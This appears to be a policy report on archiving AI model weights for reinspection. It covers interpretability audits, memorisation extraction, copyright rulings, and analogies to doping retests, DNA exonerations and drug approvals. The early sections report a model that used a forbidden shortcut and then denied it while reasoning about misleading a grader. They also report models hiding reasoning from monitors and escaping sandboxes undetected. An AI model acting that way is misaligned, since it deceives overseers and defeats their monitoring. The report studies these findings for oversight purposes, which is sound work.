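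Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested the same kinds of tool on natural behaviour. In one example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread code that produced random numbers. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts when the code's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". For many cases like this, AI predictors had to say whether a proposed change to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour. Some saw only the conversation, while others could also use activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders.

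None of the three tools improved the predictions. This held for predictors from three companies, and an AI agent that spent a night trying to get more out of the tools could not change the result. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. Among the changes that altered the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the causal link in 0.6% of cases.

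This is a serious warning about applying results from auditing games to ordinary models, but it does not show that the tools would miss a hidden aim that arose naturally. Something in the prompt causes the model to misread a variable name, whereas a persistent aim might well show up where nothing in the prompt explains it, as a planted aim does. The researchers also did not let the tools alter the model's activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment they were trying to predict.

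Some evidence from real use supports the other side. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Autoencoder descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the user's supposed native language, which led Anthropic's researchers to faulty training data with translated questions but untranslated answers. During training, Claude Mythos Preview used a forbidden shortcut and then wrote that it had not. Autoencoder descriptions indicated that it was reasoning about how to mislead a grader.

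Karvonen, Ong and colleagues reply that the published explanations were not very surprising. They examined four case studies, including the Russian answers, and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. A tool can still save time by pointing to the right guess, but finding something nobody would have suspected is a bigger achievement. None of these studies found a released model with a serious hidden aim that an earlier audit had missed. If detection rates are as low as in the auditing games, this is weak evidence that no such models exist.

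### Whether newer models are harder to inspect

Inspection tools have improved since 2024, but the models have also changed. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to map how audits, monitoring and incident investigations might become less effective. By December the institute had measurements, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

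One of those properties is that models tend to write out their reasoning when a problem is hard. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, cites the report as finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed only problems of about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

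The institute also asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are environments that restrict what a program can reach. A monitor watched their actions but did not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandboxes, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off.

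These results concern what models can do when instructed, and they do not show how often models evade monitors unprompted. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, reported in September that models may be becoming safer even as they become harder to monitor. These trends can both be real, but if the safety evidence comes from reading what models write, losing that evidence makes it harder to know whether models are still becoming safer. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended, which makes tracking what they do more important. Yet AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

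An archived model's abilities are fixed, while the tools for inspecting it keep improving. Tools that work well on older models may fail on a new one. Inspectors can also afford to build special tools for some older models. The main stage of training an autoencoder for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 chips, which costs about $1,700 at $3 per chip-hour. Training one for the largest models would cost far more. Reading every word of a long transcript also remains impractical.

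Regulators should not assume that a method which exposed faults in last year's models will work on this year's. Before relying on a clean result for a new model, they could ask the developer to plant several known behaviours in copies of that model and report how many the auditors found. A low score would show that the audit was inadequate, but a high score would not prove the opposite, because planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones.

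## Extraction and the legal question of what a model contains

In 2025, courts in San Francisco, Munich and London each considered how much of other people's work an AI model had retained. The judges could not determine this from the weights, so they relied on what people had extracted from the models with the methods available at the time. Those methods have since improved, so each finding can now be compared with newer results.

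Lawyers disagree about whether "contains" is the right word. In The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026), Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who has represented Meta and Stability AI, was unsure whether a model contains a copy of a book or a set of instructions for making one on request. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue in *The Files Are in the Computer* (2024) that any text a model can reproduce from memory must be in its weights, because "there is nowhere else it could be". On either view, the usual evidence is that someone has extracted the text from the model.

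### Measuring what a model has memorised

In the standard test, researchers give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage and check whether it reproduces the next 50, about 38 words, exactly. In the simplest version, the model always picks the most likely next token, so it either passes or fails. In ordinary use, though, a model chooses at random among likely tokens, so the same opening can lead to different continuations.

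Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore calculated the probability of the exact continuation,

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀,

where each factor is the probability the model gives to the correct next token after everything before it. Long products of this kind are usually tiny. A model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would reproduce the passage only 0.5% of the time. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, or one attempt in a thousand. As a check, they tried a novel published after the model's training. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, no passage in it reached even one in a quadrillion.

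They repeated this test every ten characters through each book and reported coverage, the share of the book's text that falls within at least one extracted passage.

Coverage depends heavily on the method. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was about 12.5% with 50-token openings and nearly 80% with 800-token openings.

The result of an extraction test also depends on what counts as a match. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) give an example from *The Great Gatsby*. An older Llama model's most likely continuation differs slightly from the book, so the pass-or-fail test finds no match. Yet the model produces the exact text about one time in seven, and counting two near-identical versions as matches raises the chance of a match to at least 36%.

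### Results by model and book

The 2025 study covered 200 books and 14 open-weight models. This table shows coverage for two of the books, counting only passages with a probability of at least 1%.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, is the first named plaintiff in the case against Meta. Most of the plaintiffs' books gave similarly low results. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from the collection of pirated books the researchers used, but it had memorised effectively all of *1984*. Given only the opening words of *Harry Potter*, it generated a nearly exact copy of the whole book.

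These were base models, which simply continue a text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models, which have safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text. The table gives their best single run on *Harry Potter*, counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage (words) |
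|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 |

Most other runs recovered 10% of a book or less, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced nearly all of *1984*. The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table does not rank the models by how much they memorised. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, and a more thorough search recovered more text from the model. Ahmed and colleagues therefore call their figures a loose lower bound.

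### Memorised text that nobody could extract

Better methods can also show that researchers have overcounted memorised text. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, compared text from a model's training data with similar text that it could not have seen. The model OLMo 2 32B correctly completed 7.5% of ten-token passages from Wikipedia entries in its training data, but also about 1.8% of those from later entries. Roughly a quarter of the passages that seemed memorised could therefore have been merely predictable. With 50-token passages the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so a long match is much better evidence of memorisation than a short one.

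For books, the researchers paired each title with a newer one by the same author. The highest probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave to any passage of the new book, after they had removed quotations from older works, became the bar for the old one. The bars were extremely low, between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By this measure the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but most of that text would never appear in practice. The chance of seeing a passage at least once in n attempts is

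1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

so a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ needs about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance. Only 12.3% of the novel was recoverable word for word within 100,000 attempts.

A court asking what the model holds might therefore use the first figure, while one asking what users can obtain would use the second. Either court would also have to decide whose method to trust. Mealey's *Mosaic Copyright Defendants* (2026) reports that in July 2026, defendants in a Californian case challenged a witness who had asked ChatGPT whether a model had memorised certain works and then repeated its answers.

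### Three courts and three questions

*Kadrey v. Meta* was mainly about what users can obtain. Thirteen authors sued Meta for training Llama on their books, and on 25 June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the training was fair use, an American copyright exception that permits some unlicensed copying. According to Legal Newsline, he wrote that even under prompts designed to extract text, Llama "will not produce more than 50 words" of any plaintiff's book. Mondaq's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* explains that neither side's expert got the models to reproduce more than 50 words and punctuation marks, and that Meta had trained them further to stop them from reproducing certain text. The finding helped Meta because a model that printed long passages could replace the books. The plaintiffs also lost because they had too little evidence of other harm to their market.

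GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known authors. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in reproducible form, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. The court held that the lyrics' presence in the models was itself a reproduction under copyright law, and that printing them for a user was another. The evidence was that simple questions brought out large parts of the lyrics word for word. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* also mentions that the probabilities for the memorised tokens were often close to 100%. The court rejected OpenAI's argument that the exception for text and data mining covered memorisation. OpenAI has appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court.

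In London, Getty Images argued that Stability AI had brought an "infringing copy" into Britain by distributing its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected that argument on 4 November 2025. Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that, on the evidence, the weights had never contained or stored copies of Getty's photographs, and that the judge held that such a model is not an infringing copy. Getty had already dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain.

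The judge allowed Getty to appeal in December 2025 and described the appeal as "a pure question of law" (quoted in Chambers' *Copyright and AI remain in focus for 2026*). According to Tobitt (2025), Getty contends that an infringing copy need not involve an actual copy. If the Court of Appeal agrees, a claim of this kind could succeed without evidence that the weights store the pictures, and better extraction would matter much less.

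### Whether later results contradict the rulings

The study of commercial models does not contradict any of these rulings, because it did not test any of the models at issue and none of the books it used were by the Kadrey plaintiffs.

Ta-Nehisi Coates was among the plaintiffs in Kadrey, and the 2025 study found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised much of his book *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The July 2026 test put the share at 31.3%. But each test passage was only about 38 words long, within the judge's limit of 50, and some of the passages counted in the 31.3% are far too improbable to appear in use. The researchers also tested a base model without Meta's further training. To contradict the judge, someone would have to extract more than 50 consecutive words of a plaintiff's book from a version of Llama that his finding covered. The results make that more plausible for Coates's book, but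 they do not establish it.

The London finding concerned Getty's photographs. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered about a hundred training images from Stable Diffusion, mostly pictures that appeared many times in its training data. Their work shows that the model could memorise images, but not that it memorised Getty's.

The Munich finding would be harder to overturn with a better method, because the models did output the lyrics. OpenAI could ask for a comparison with similar lyrics written after the models' training. If the models completed those equally well, GEMA's evidence would no longer be convincing, but they seem unlikely to do so for long passages. If ChatGPT now refused to print the lyrics, that would prove little, because the weights could still contain them. A new test would require the versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4o that the court considered.

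### When a model counts as anonymous

Data-protection authorities face a similar question about personal data, and the European Data Protection Board advised them on it in Opinion 28/2024. The EU's data-protection regulation does not apply to anonymous models, but the Board refused to assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that somebody could extract personal data from the training set directly from the model, and an insignificant likelihood that a user could obtain it through queries, deliberately or by accident.

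The assessment must cover all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given their cost, the time they take and the available technology. "Anyone else" includes people who were never supposed to have access. A model that anyone can download therefore needs stronger evidence than one that only a few employees can reach. Authorities should also look at how the developer tested the model against known attacks, such as making it repeat training data or working out whether a particular person's record was in that data.

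The Board gave no figure for "insignificant", and a small probability can matter when a model receives many queries. If a chatbot revealed a patient's diagnosis once in a million relevant queries, and received ten million such queries a day, it would reveal the diagnosis about ten times a day.

This test can change a model's legal status while its weights stay the same. Suppose Linnet's developer reasonably concludes in January that nobody could extract personal data from it, and in September researchers publish an inexpensive way to do so. The Board's predecessor addressed a similar problem in 2007, when it advised anyone planning to keep data for ten years to consider whether identification might become possible in the ninth year, which would make the data personal at that moment. On that reading, Linnet was anonymous in January and stopped being anonymous once the new method was reasonably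 likely to be used. But if the developer had failed to try a known attack, its January assessment would have been wrong from the start. The Munich court's approach to copyright leaves less room for such a change, because a copy in the weights has been there since training.

Once the model is no longer anonymous, storing and running it count as processing personal data, so the developer needs a legal basis and must deal with requests for access and erasure. The Board accepted that unlawful training need not affect the later use of an anonymous model, but if the model is no longer anonymous, an authority can consider whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful too. A company that obtained the model from someone else may have to show that it checked how the developer had trained it. The authority can impose fines or restrictions and, in serious cases, order deletion. It doesn't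 have to reopen an old decision to do this, because the processing continues.

### After judgment

A party that has lost a lawsuit in an American federal court has a harder task, because Rule 60(b) sets a one-year limit and requires the party to show that it could not have found the new evidence in time with reasonable diligence. Courts generally also require the evidence to concern facts that existed at the time of trial. An extraction from unchanged weights arguably meets that condition, since the text was already in them, but a judge could treat it as a new expert opinion that the party should have obtained earlier. The rule's catch-all ground has no fixed deadline, but a party cannot use it to avoid the one-year limit on new evidence, and the Supreme Court confirmed in *BLOM Bank v. Honickman* (2025) that it requires extraordinary circumstances.

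The Kadrey authors are in a better position because their case has not ended. A claim about Meta's sharing of pirated books remains, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey v. Meta gets scheduling order* (2026) gives 25 February 2027 as the hearing date. Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* reports that in July 2026 the judge made the authors wait to appeal his fair-use ruling. Under Rule 54(b) he can revise that ruling at any time before final judgment, so the one-year period has not begun. The authors would still need his permission to ask for reconsideration, and would have to explain why they had not produced the evidence sooner. That could be difficult if they relied on the 2025 method, because its inventors published it a month before the ruling.

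Other authors can sue Meta with newer evidence without reopening this case, because the judge wrote, in a passage quoted by the Authors Guild, that his ruling affects only the thirteen plaintiffs.

English courts apply the test from *Ladd v Marshall* (1954) when a party offers new evidence on appeal. The party must show that it could not have obtained the evidence for the trial with reasonable diligence, and that the evidence is apparently credible and would probably have had an important influence on the result. The normal deadline for appealing is 21 days, though a court can extend it. The Court of Appeal will reopen its own decisions only in exceptional circumstances, to avoid real injustice.

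A new English lawsuit may be easier. If Stability distributed Stable Diffusion again after the judgment, Getty could sue over that distribution. The court would normally hold Getty to the earlier finding about the weights, but *Arnold v National Westminster Bank* (1991) allows an exception for important new material that a party could not have found with reasonable diligence. A new way of extracting images might qualify.

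In Germany, OpenAI or GEMA can offer new evidence in the pending appeal if it was not negligent in failing to offer that evidence earlier. After the judgment becomes final, the case can be reopened only on narrow grounds, including perjury, forgery and the discovery of an existing document that would have led to a better result for the party seeking to reopen it. A new expert report generally does not count as such a document. The party must act within one month of learning of the ground and, for most grounds, no later than five years after the judgment becomes final.

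German law makes an exception for parentage. Section 185 of its act on family proceedings lets a person reopen a final parentage decision by presenting a new expert report that would have changed the result, alone or together with the earlier evidence. The usual time limits do not apply. Legislators could write a similar rule for findings about what a model contains, at least where a continuing ban or permission depends on them. However, parentage is a lasting status, and a genetic test is far more reliable than most ways of inspecting a model. Before reopening a case, a court should therefore require a comparison with text that was not in the model's training data. A new inspection would also be possible only if somebody still had the weights.

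## Stored samples and old convictions tested again

Sports authorities and criminal courts have long kept samples after a decision and tested them again when better methods appeared, as supporters of weight retention propose doing with AI models. The two fields usually correct opposite errors. A retested urine sample can show that a cleared athlete was doping, while a retested crime-scene swab can show that a jury convicted the wrong person. An approved model is more like the cleared athlete, since the usual fear is that the first inspection missed something.

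### Olympic samples from Beijing and London

An athlete's urine goes into two bottles, A and B. The laboratory tests the A sample and leaves B sealed. The International Olympic Committee has stored all the samples from its Games since Athens 2004, according to the International Testing Agency (ITA, 2023), which has run the Olympic anti-doping programme since 2018. The ITA will keep the samples from this year's Winter Games in a central store for up to ten years (ITA, 2026).

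The largest retests covered Beijing 2008 and London 2012. The Beijing figures come from the IOC (2017) and the London results from the ITA's *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022).

| Games | Tests at the Games | Samples retested | Violations found | Violations per 100 retests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing 2008 | 4,800 | 1,053 | 65 | 6.2 |
| London 2012 | 5,000 | 2,727 | 73 | 2.7 |

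The IOC withdrew 31 London medals and reallocated 46. The second number is larger because several athletes can move up when one loses a medal. The IOC's list for Beijing marks 43 of the 65 athletes as medallists. *Perception of the Current Anti-doping Regime* (2018) reports that at least 75 medals from the two Games had been withdrawn by 2017.

The rates do not show how common doping was, because officials chose samples by risk, using intelligence about particular sports, countries and athletes. They seem to have chosen well. By November 2017 the IOC had handled 44 cases from the first 584 London samples it selected, or one in 13. The remaining 2,100 or so samples added only 29, for a total of 73. A regulator with a limited budget could similarly start with the models whose approvals look weakest.

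Most of the new cases came from a single advance in chemistry. The body breaks steroids down into metabolites, which pass into the urine. An athlete who stopped taking a steroid early enough could pass the older tests, because the metabolites used to detect it had left the body. Researchers then identified long-term metabolites, which remain detectable for longer. Kolliari-Turner, Oliver and colleagues (2021), in *Doping practices in international weightlifting*, counted 61 weightlifters from the two Games who failed retests, 34 of them medallists. The laboratory had found stanozolol, dehydrochloromethyltestosterone or both in 58 of the 61 cases. In two of the London events, all three medallists failed the retests.

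Reversals of AI approvals might cluster in the same way if one new tool exposes a weakness that many models share. A long period without reversals would then be poor evidence that approvals are sound. *Institutionelle Entwicklungslinien der Anti-Doping-Politik des Internationalen Olympischen Komitees* (Wassong, 2026) reports that, as of 2013, there were 23 positive doping tests from the Athens Olympics, 14 from Beijing and 11 from London. Most of the Beijing and London cases were still undetected in frozen samples, yet the decline was publicly taken as evidence that doping was coming under control.

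Retesting finds fewer new positives when the first test was better. The laboratory at the 2016 Rio Games already had the method that produced most of the London cases. The ITA (2026) reported ten positive results from Rio in January 2026, when the programme was nearly complete, and announced one more in March (ITA, 2026). The comparison is rough because officials selected the samples for each programme separately, but it suggests that retesting need not reverse a large batch of results every time.

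Late correction has limits even when it works. AP's *Medalist among 7 athletes caught doping in fresh tests from 2016 Rio* mentions a sprinter who had placed eighth in the women's 200 metres final. If the violation stands, she kept another runner out of that final, and a retest cannot undo that. *Perception of the Current Anti-doping Regime* also reports that athletes think the threat of a later retest deters doping only half as much as the risk of prompt detection. Developers may also give less weight to a distant reinspection, particularly if the managers who approve a release expect to have left by then.

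### The rules for a second test

Officials can punish an athlete after a retest only for something that was against the rules when the sample was taken. The heart drug meldonium, for example, joined the banned list in January 2016, so finding it in a sample from the 2012 London Games would not have revealed a violation. The steroids in the Rio samples were already on the 2016 list. The New Zealand Sport Integrity Commission's *Article 23* states the general principle that a panel applies the substantive rules in force when the violation occurred, unless it decides that a later, milder rule should apply.

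Linnet's developer could ask for the same protection, so that the January release would not violate the new rule introduced in June against helping skilled intruders. The September method is different because it only provides new evidence under an old rule.

The World Anti-Doping Agency's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026) takes effect in January 2027. Article 17 gives authorities ten years from the alleged violation to notify the athlete or make a reasonable attempt to notify them. The limit for London was eight years. A case can finish after the deadline if the notice came in time. The Belarusian wrestler Soslan Daurov gave a sample on 12 August 2016, and the ITA reports that a sports tribunal found a violation on 18 September 2026, ten years and five weeks later.

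Each retest uses up some of the stored urine, which makes it hard to decide when to retest. The IOC preferred to wait until new tests existed and, without a good reason to act sooner, until near the eight-year limit. Waiting gives chemists more time but leaves less time to notify athletes, and a doping athlete may keep competing in the meantime. For the Rio samples, the ITA therefore began with athletes who were still active and might compete in Paris in 2024.

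Under WADA's code, once a laboratory has reported a sample as negative, only WADA or the organisation that ordered its collection can direct further analysis, although either may permit another authority to do so. WADA and any authority given this permission must pay for the storage or analysis they initiate. WADA can take possession of any stored sample without notice. An AI regulator with that power would not have to wait for a developer to decide that there were "reasonable grounds" to look again.

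An athlete who tests positive can ask the laboratory to analyse the B sample. If that analysis doesn't confirm the first result, the ordinary charge based on the presence of a drug normally fails. The authority must prove its case to the "comfortable satisfaction" of the hearing panel, a standard between the balance of probabilities and proof beyond reasonable doubt. It doesn't have to prove intent, so its case depends heavily on the chemistry. The World Anti-Doping Code presumes a method valid only if it has passed peer review or WADA has approved it after consulting scientists. Athletes can try to rebut that presumption.

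These precautions work because the steroid tests rarely give false positives. With the 5% false-alarm rate used earlier to illustrate a weak AI tool, the London programme would have wrongly flagged about 130 samples, nearly twice the number of violations it found. A regulator that copied the storage programme without comparably reliable tests could do more harm than good.

A good test also doesn't help if the person who receives the result hides it. Kolliari-Turner and colleagues describe an independent investigation of the International Weightlifting Federation. The investigation found that 21 Turkish lifters had kept competing after positive tests that the federation's president knew about. The federation had also delayed notifying 18 lifters from Azerbaijan, which let them win medals in 2013. A developer that tests its own archived models and reports only to itself has a similar opportunity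 to hide results.

### DNA tests after conviction

Police and hospitals often collect blood, semen, hair or clothing after a violent crime. Before DNA profiling reached the courts in the late 1980s, laboratories could compare blood groups, which many people share. If the material still exists, a modern DNA profile can exclude a convicted person as the source of a stain or identify someone else.

The US Innocence Protection Act of 2004 requires the federal government to preserve biological evidence while anyone is in prison for the offence. The government may, however, destroy evidence if it notifies the prisoner after the appeals have ended and the prisoner does not request testing within 180 days. It may also discard bulky items if it keeps enough material for a DNA test. Someone who deliberately destroys protected evidence to prevent testing faces up to five years in prison.

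A federal prisoner who swears to being innocent can ask a court to order a test of the evidence. If a laboratory has already tested it, the prisoner can ask again when a new method is "substantially more probative". This is close to a rule that reopens cases when better instruments appear. The prisoner generally pays for the test, but the government pays for those who cannot afford it. A favourable result doesn't end the sentence automatically, because the court must also find compelling evidence that a new trial would lead to an acquittal.

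The Act covers only federal cases, and states prosecute most violent crime. Every state now has some law on DNA testing after conviction, but the duties to preserve evidence vary, and the Constitution adds little protection. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), a man had abducted and assaulted a ten-year-old boy, and police failed to refrigerate the boy's clothing, so experts could not properly test the stains. The Supreme Court held that losing potentially useful evidence violates a defendant's right to due process only if the police acted in bad faith. Larry Youngblood's conviction stood, but in 2000 a more sensitive DNA test on the remaining material excluded him, and the profile later led to another man's conviction.

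A bad-faith standard would protect very few AI models. A developer that deletes Linnet to save a few hundred dollars a year destroys evidence without trying to hide anything. It also cannot judge whether the weights would be useful, because the method needed to inspect them does not exist yet.

Keeping evidence does not guarantee anyone access to it. William Osborne, whom an Alaskan jury had convicted of kidnapping and sexual assault, offered to pay for a DNA test much more precise than the one used at his trial. The earlier test had matched him, but it would also match about one in six Black men. Alaska still had the evidence but refused to let him test it. In *District Attorney's Office v. Osborne* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that he had no free-standing constitutional right to access the evidence for testing. The majority wanted legislatures to write the rules,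 partly because judges would otherwise have to decide how long the state must keep evidence and who may test it. An archive of model weights would likewise need rules on access.

By early 2025 the National Registry of Exonerations had recorded more than 3,600 exonerations in the United States since 1989. DNA contributed to roughly one in six. The rest relied on other evidence, such as witnesses who withdrew their testimony or proof that officials had concealed something. The count cannot show how often juries are wrong, because it includes only people whose cases still had evidence to find and someone willing to pursue it.

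Virginia got something closer to an error rate by chance, because a state laboratory analyst, Mary Jane Burton, had taped pieces of the swabs and threads she tested into her case files. After DNA tests on some of these scraps cleared several prisoners, the governor ordered a wider review in 2005. The Urban Institute, a research organisation, studied more than 600 murder and sexual assault cases from 1973 to 1987. In about 5% of them, DNA ruled out the convicted person as the source of incriminating evidence in a way that supported exoneration. For sexual assault alone, the figure was between 8% and 15%, depending on how one counts unclear results.

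A regulator could measure the reliability of AI approvals in a similar way. It would keep every approved model for a few years, then retest all of them, or a random sample, with the best tools available. Retesting only the models that draw complaints or suspicion finds more errors for the money, but it can't show how reliable approvals are in general.

DNA evidence has also led courts to overturn acquittals, though American law forbids retrying an acquitted person for the same offence. A 2003 law lets England's Court of Appeal quash an acquittal for a serious crime if there is new and compelling evidence and a retrial is in the interests of justice. Gary Dobson was acquitted in 1996 of murdering Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager in London. Scientists later found a tiny trace of Lawrence's blood on a jacket that police had kept since 1993, and a jury convicted Dobson in 2012. Quashing an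 acquittal is the closest criminal precedent to withdrawing a model's approval, and the law sets stricter conditions for it than for retesting an athlete.

### When the method was the mistake

Sometimes better science discredits the original test instead of supplying a new result. For decades, FBI examiners compared hairs from crime scenes with suspects' hairs under a microscope. The comparison could exclude some people, but nobody knew how many others had similar hair. In 2002 two FBI scientists, Max Houck and Bruce Budowle, reported that DNA testing had contradicted 9 of 80 apparent matches.

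The FBI and the Justice Department later began reviewing old cases with the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. They looked for testimony that went beyond the science, such as a claim that a hair came from one particular person, or an invented probability. They identified about 3,000 cases from before 2000 in which an examiner's report or testimony might have implicated someone. By March 2015 they had reviewed about 500, including 268 trials in which the testimony had helped the prosecution. The testimony contained errors in 257 of those trials, or 96%. At least 35 of the defendants had received death sentences, and examiners had made errors in 33 of those cases.

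These figures do not mean that 96% of the defendants were innocent, because an examiner can overstate a match to a guilty person's hair, and the other evidence may have been strong. But the errors mattered in some cases. Santae Tribble spent 28 years in prison for the murder of a Washington taxi driver after a prosecutor told jurors there was perhaps one chance in ten million that the hair was someone else's. DNA tests showed that none of the hairs was Tribble's and that one came from a dog.

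The Justice Department offered new DNA tests if a judge or prosecutor asked for them, and in federal cases agreed not to argue that a challenge came too late. But the review depended on finding the transcripts. According to *The Washington Post*, police or prosecutors had not answered requests for information in about 700 cases. The FBI had also taught the method to hundreds of state examiners, whose cases its review did not cover.

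If a probe or an activation oracle proved unreliable in the same way after regulators had used it to clear many models, they would need to know which approvals had depended on it. A public register of the methods behind each approval would let them find those models quickly, without searching years of reports. Reviewers could start by rereading the records, as the FBI's reviewers did, and rerun models only where the discredited method had affected the decision.

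### Convictions and changed science

In 2013 Texas gave prisoners a dedicated way to challenge convictions using new scientific evidence. Article 11.073 of its Code of Criminal Procedure covers scientific evidence that was unavailable at trial or that contradicts what the prosecution relied on. The prisoner must show that nobody could have found the evidence earlier with reasonable diligence, that it is admissible, and that a jury hearing it would probably not have convicted. Judges also consider whether the scientific field or method has changed. In 2015, following the case of Neal Robbins, the legislature told them to consider changes in the expert's own knowledge as well. A medical examiner in that case had withdrawn her opinion that a child was suffocated.

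*An Unfulfilled Promise* (2024), by the nonprofit law firm Texas Defender Service, reports that the state's highest criminal court had ruled on 74 applications by the end of 2023 and granted 15, about one in five. None of the successful applicants was on death row. Nearly three-quarters of the successes involved DNA, which suggests that judges are much more willing to reopen a case because of a precise new measurement than because experts disagree. The court has since become a little more receptive to changes in expert opinion. In October 2024 it granted Andrew Roark a new trial because medical opinion on shaken baby syndrome had changed, and a year later it halted Robert Roberson's execution so that a trial judge could consider whether the same reasoning applied to him.

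An approval rule could use a version of the Texas question: would the regulator probably have approved Linnet if it had known September's result? A demonstration that Linnet gets through a network would usually be enough to answer it. A disputed reading of Linnet's activations would be more like the evidence in the shaken-baby cases, and regulators should expect challenges based on such readings to succeed less often.

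### What would differ for model weights

Reopening old results has worked best where someone independent held the stored sample or evidence and had a budget and a duty to re-examine it. Some of the main features of this arrangement apply to AI models better than others.

| Feature | Olympic samples | American convictions | An archived model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custody | Central store run by the ITA | Mostly police, laboratories and courts | Usually the developer |
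| Time limit | Ten years to notify the athlete | Federal evidence kept while the person is in prison | No general rule |
| Second sample | Sealed B bottle | Whatever material is left | An exact copy |
| Standard of proof | "Comfortable satisfaction" | Compelling evidence under the federal Act; more likely than not in Texas | Not settled |
| Who pays to look | Sports authorities | The prisoner, the state or a charity | Nobody in particular |

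A model's weights do not decay, and inspectors can copy them perfectly, so a regulator would never have to save Linnet for a better test the way the IOC saves urine samples. The regulator could run every promising method as soon as it appeared, and ten teams could work on identical copies at once.

The copies are less useful as a second sample. An athlete's B bottle protects against contamination or a mix-up in the laboratory, and a second copy of Linnet would likewise reveal a damaged or altered file. But an unreliable tool would make the same mistake on both copies, so the second check should use a different method.

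The federal rule on evidence is a better guide to the time limit than the sporting rule. Ten years from release would be too short for a model still in use and perhaps needlessly long for one that hardly anyone used. A rule could instead require the developer to keep the weights while anyone uses the model or another approval depends on it, and afterwards for as long as injured people can sue. Before deleting the weights, the developer could give public notice and allow regulators, researchers and claimants 180 days to object.

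Theft is a far more serious concern for stored models than for stored urine samples, and a central store like the ITA's would keep many dangerous models in one place. Dividing them among separate custodians would reduce that risk.

A urine sample contains the evidence to be retested, but custodians of a model must also keep the prompts, filters and software used with it. If they did not keep the filter used in January, an inspector could not tell later whether that filter would have stopped an intruder.

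## Approvals of drugs, pesticides, aircraft and security products reopened

Retests of athletes and prisoners concern past events, but people go on using drugs, pesticides, aircraft and security chips after regulators approve them. This makes the regulators' situation more like that of someone who approved Linnet in January. They have to decide what to do about a product while they are still working out what a new finding means.

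### New warnings and rare withdrawals

American drug law already has the kind of reopening trigger that supporters of revisable certification want for AI. Section 505(e) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires the government to withdraw a drug's approval, after offering the manufacturer a hearing, if new evidence leaves the drug's safety unproven. This applies even when the drug itself has not changed. The evidence can expressly include "tests by new methods" or by methods that did not seem reasonably applicable at the time of approval.

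In a 2017 study in the medical journal JAMA, Nicholas Downing and colleagues measured how often new safety problems emerge after drugs are approved. They followed the 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 until February 2017, counting withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a label) and FDA safety communications. Fricker, a medical reporter, writes that there were 123 such events, that the first typically came 4.2 years after approval, and that they had affected 30.8% of the medicines within ten years.

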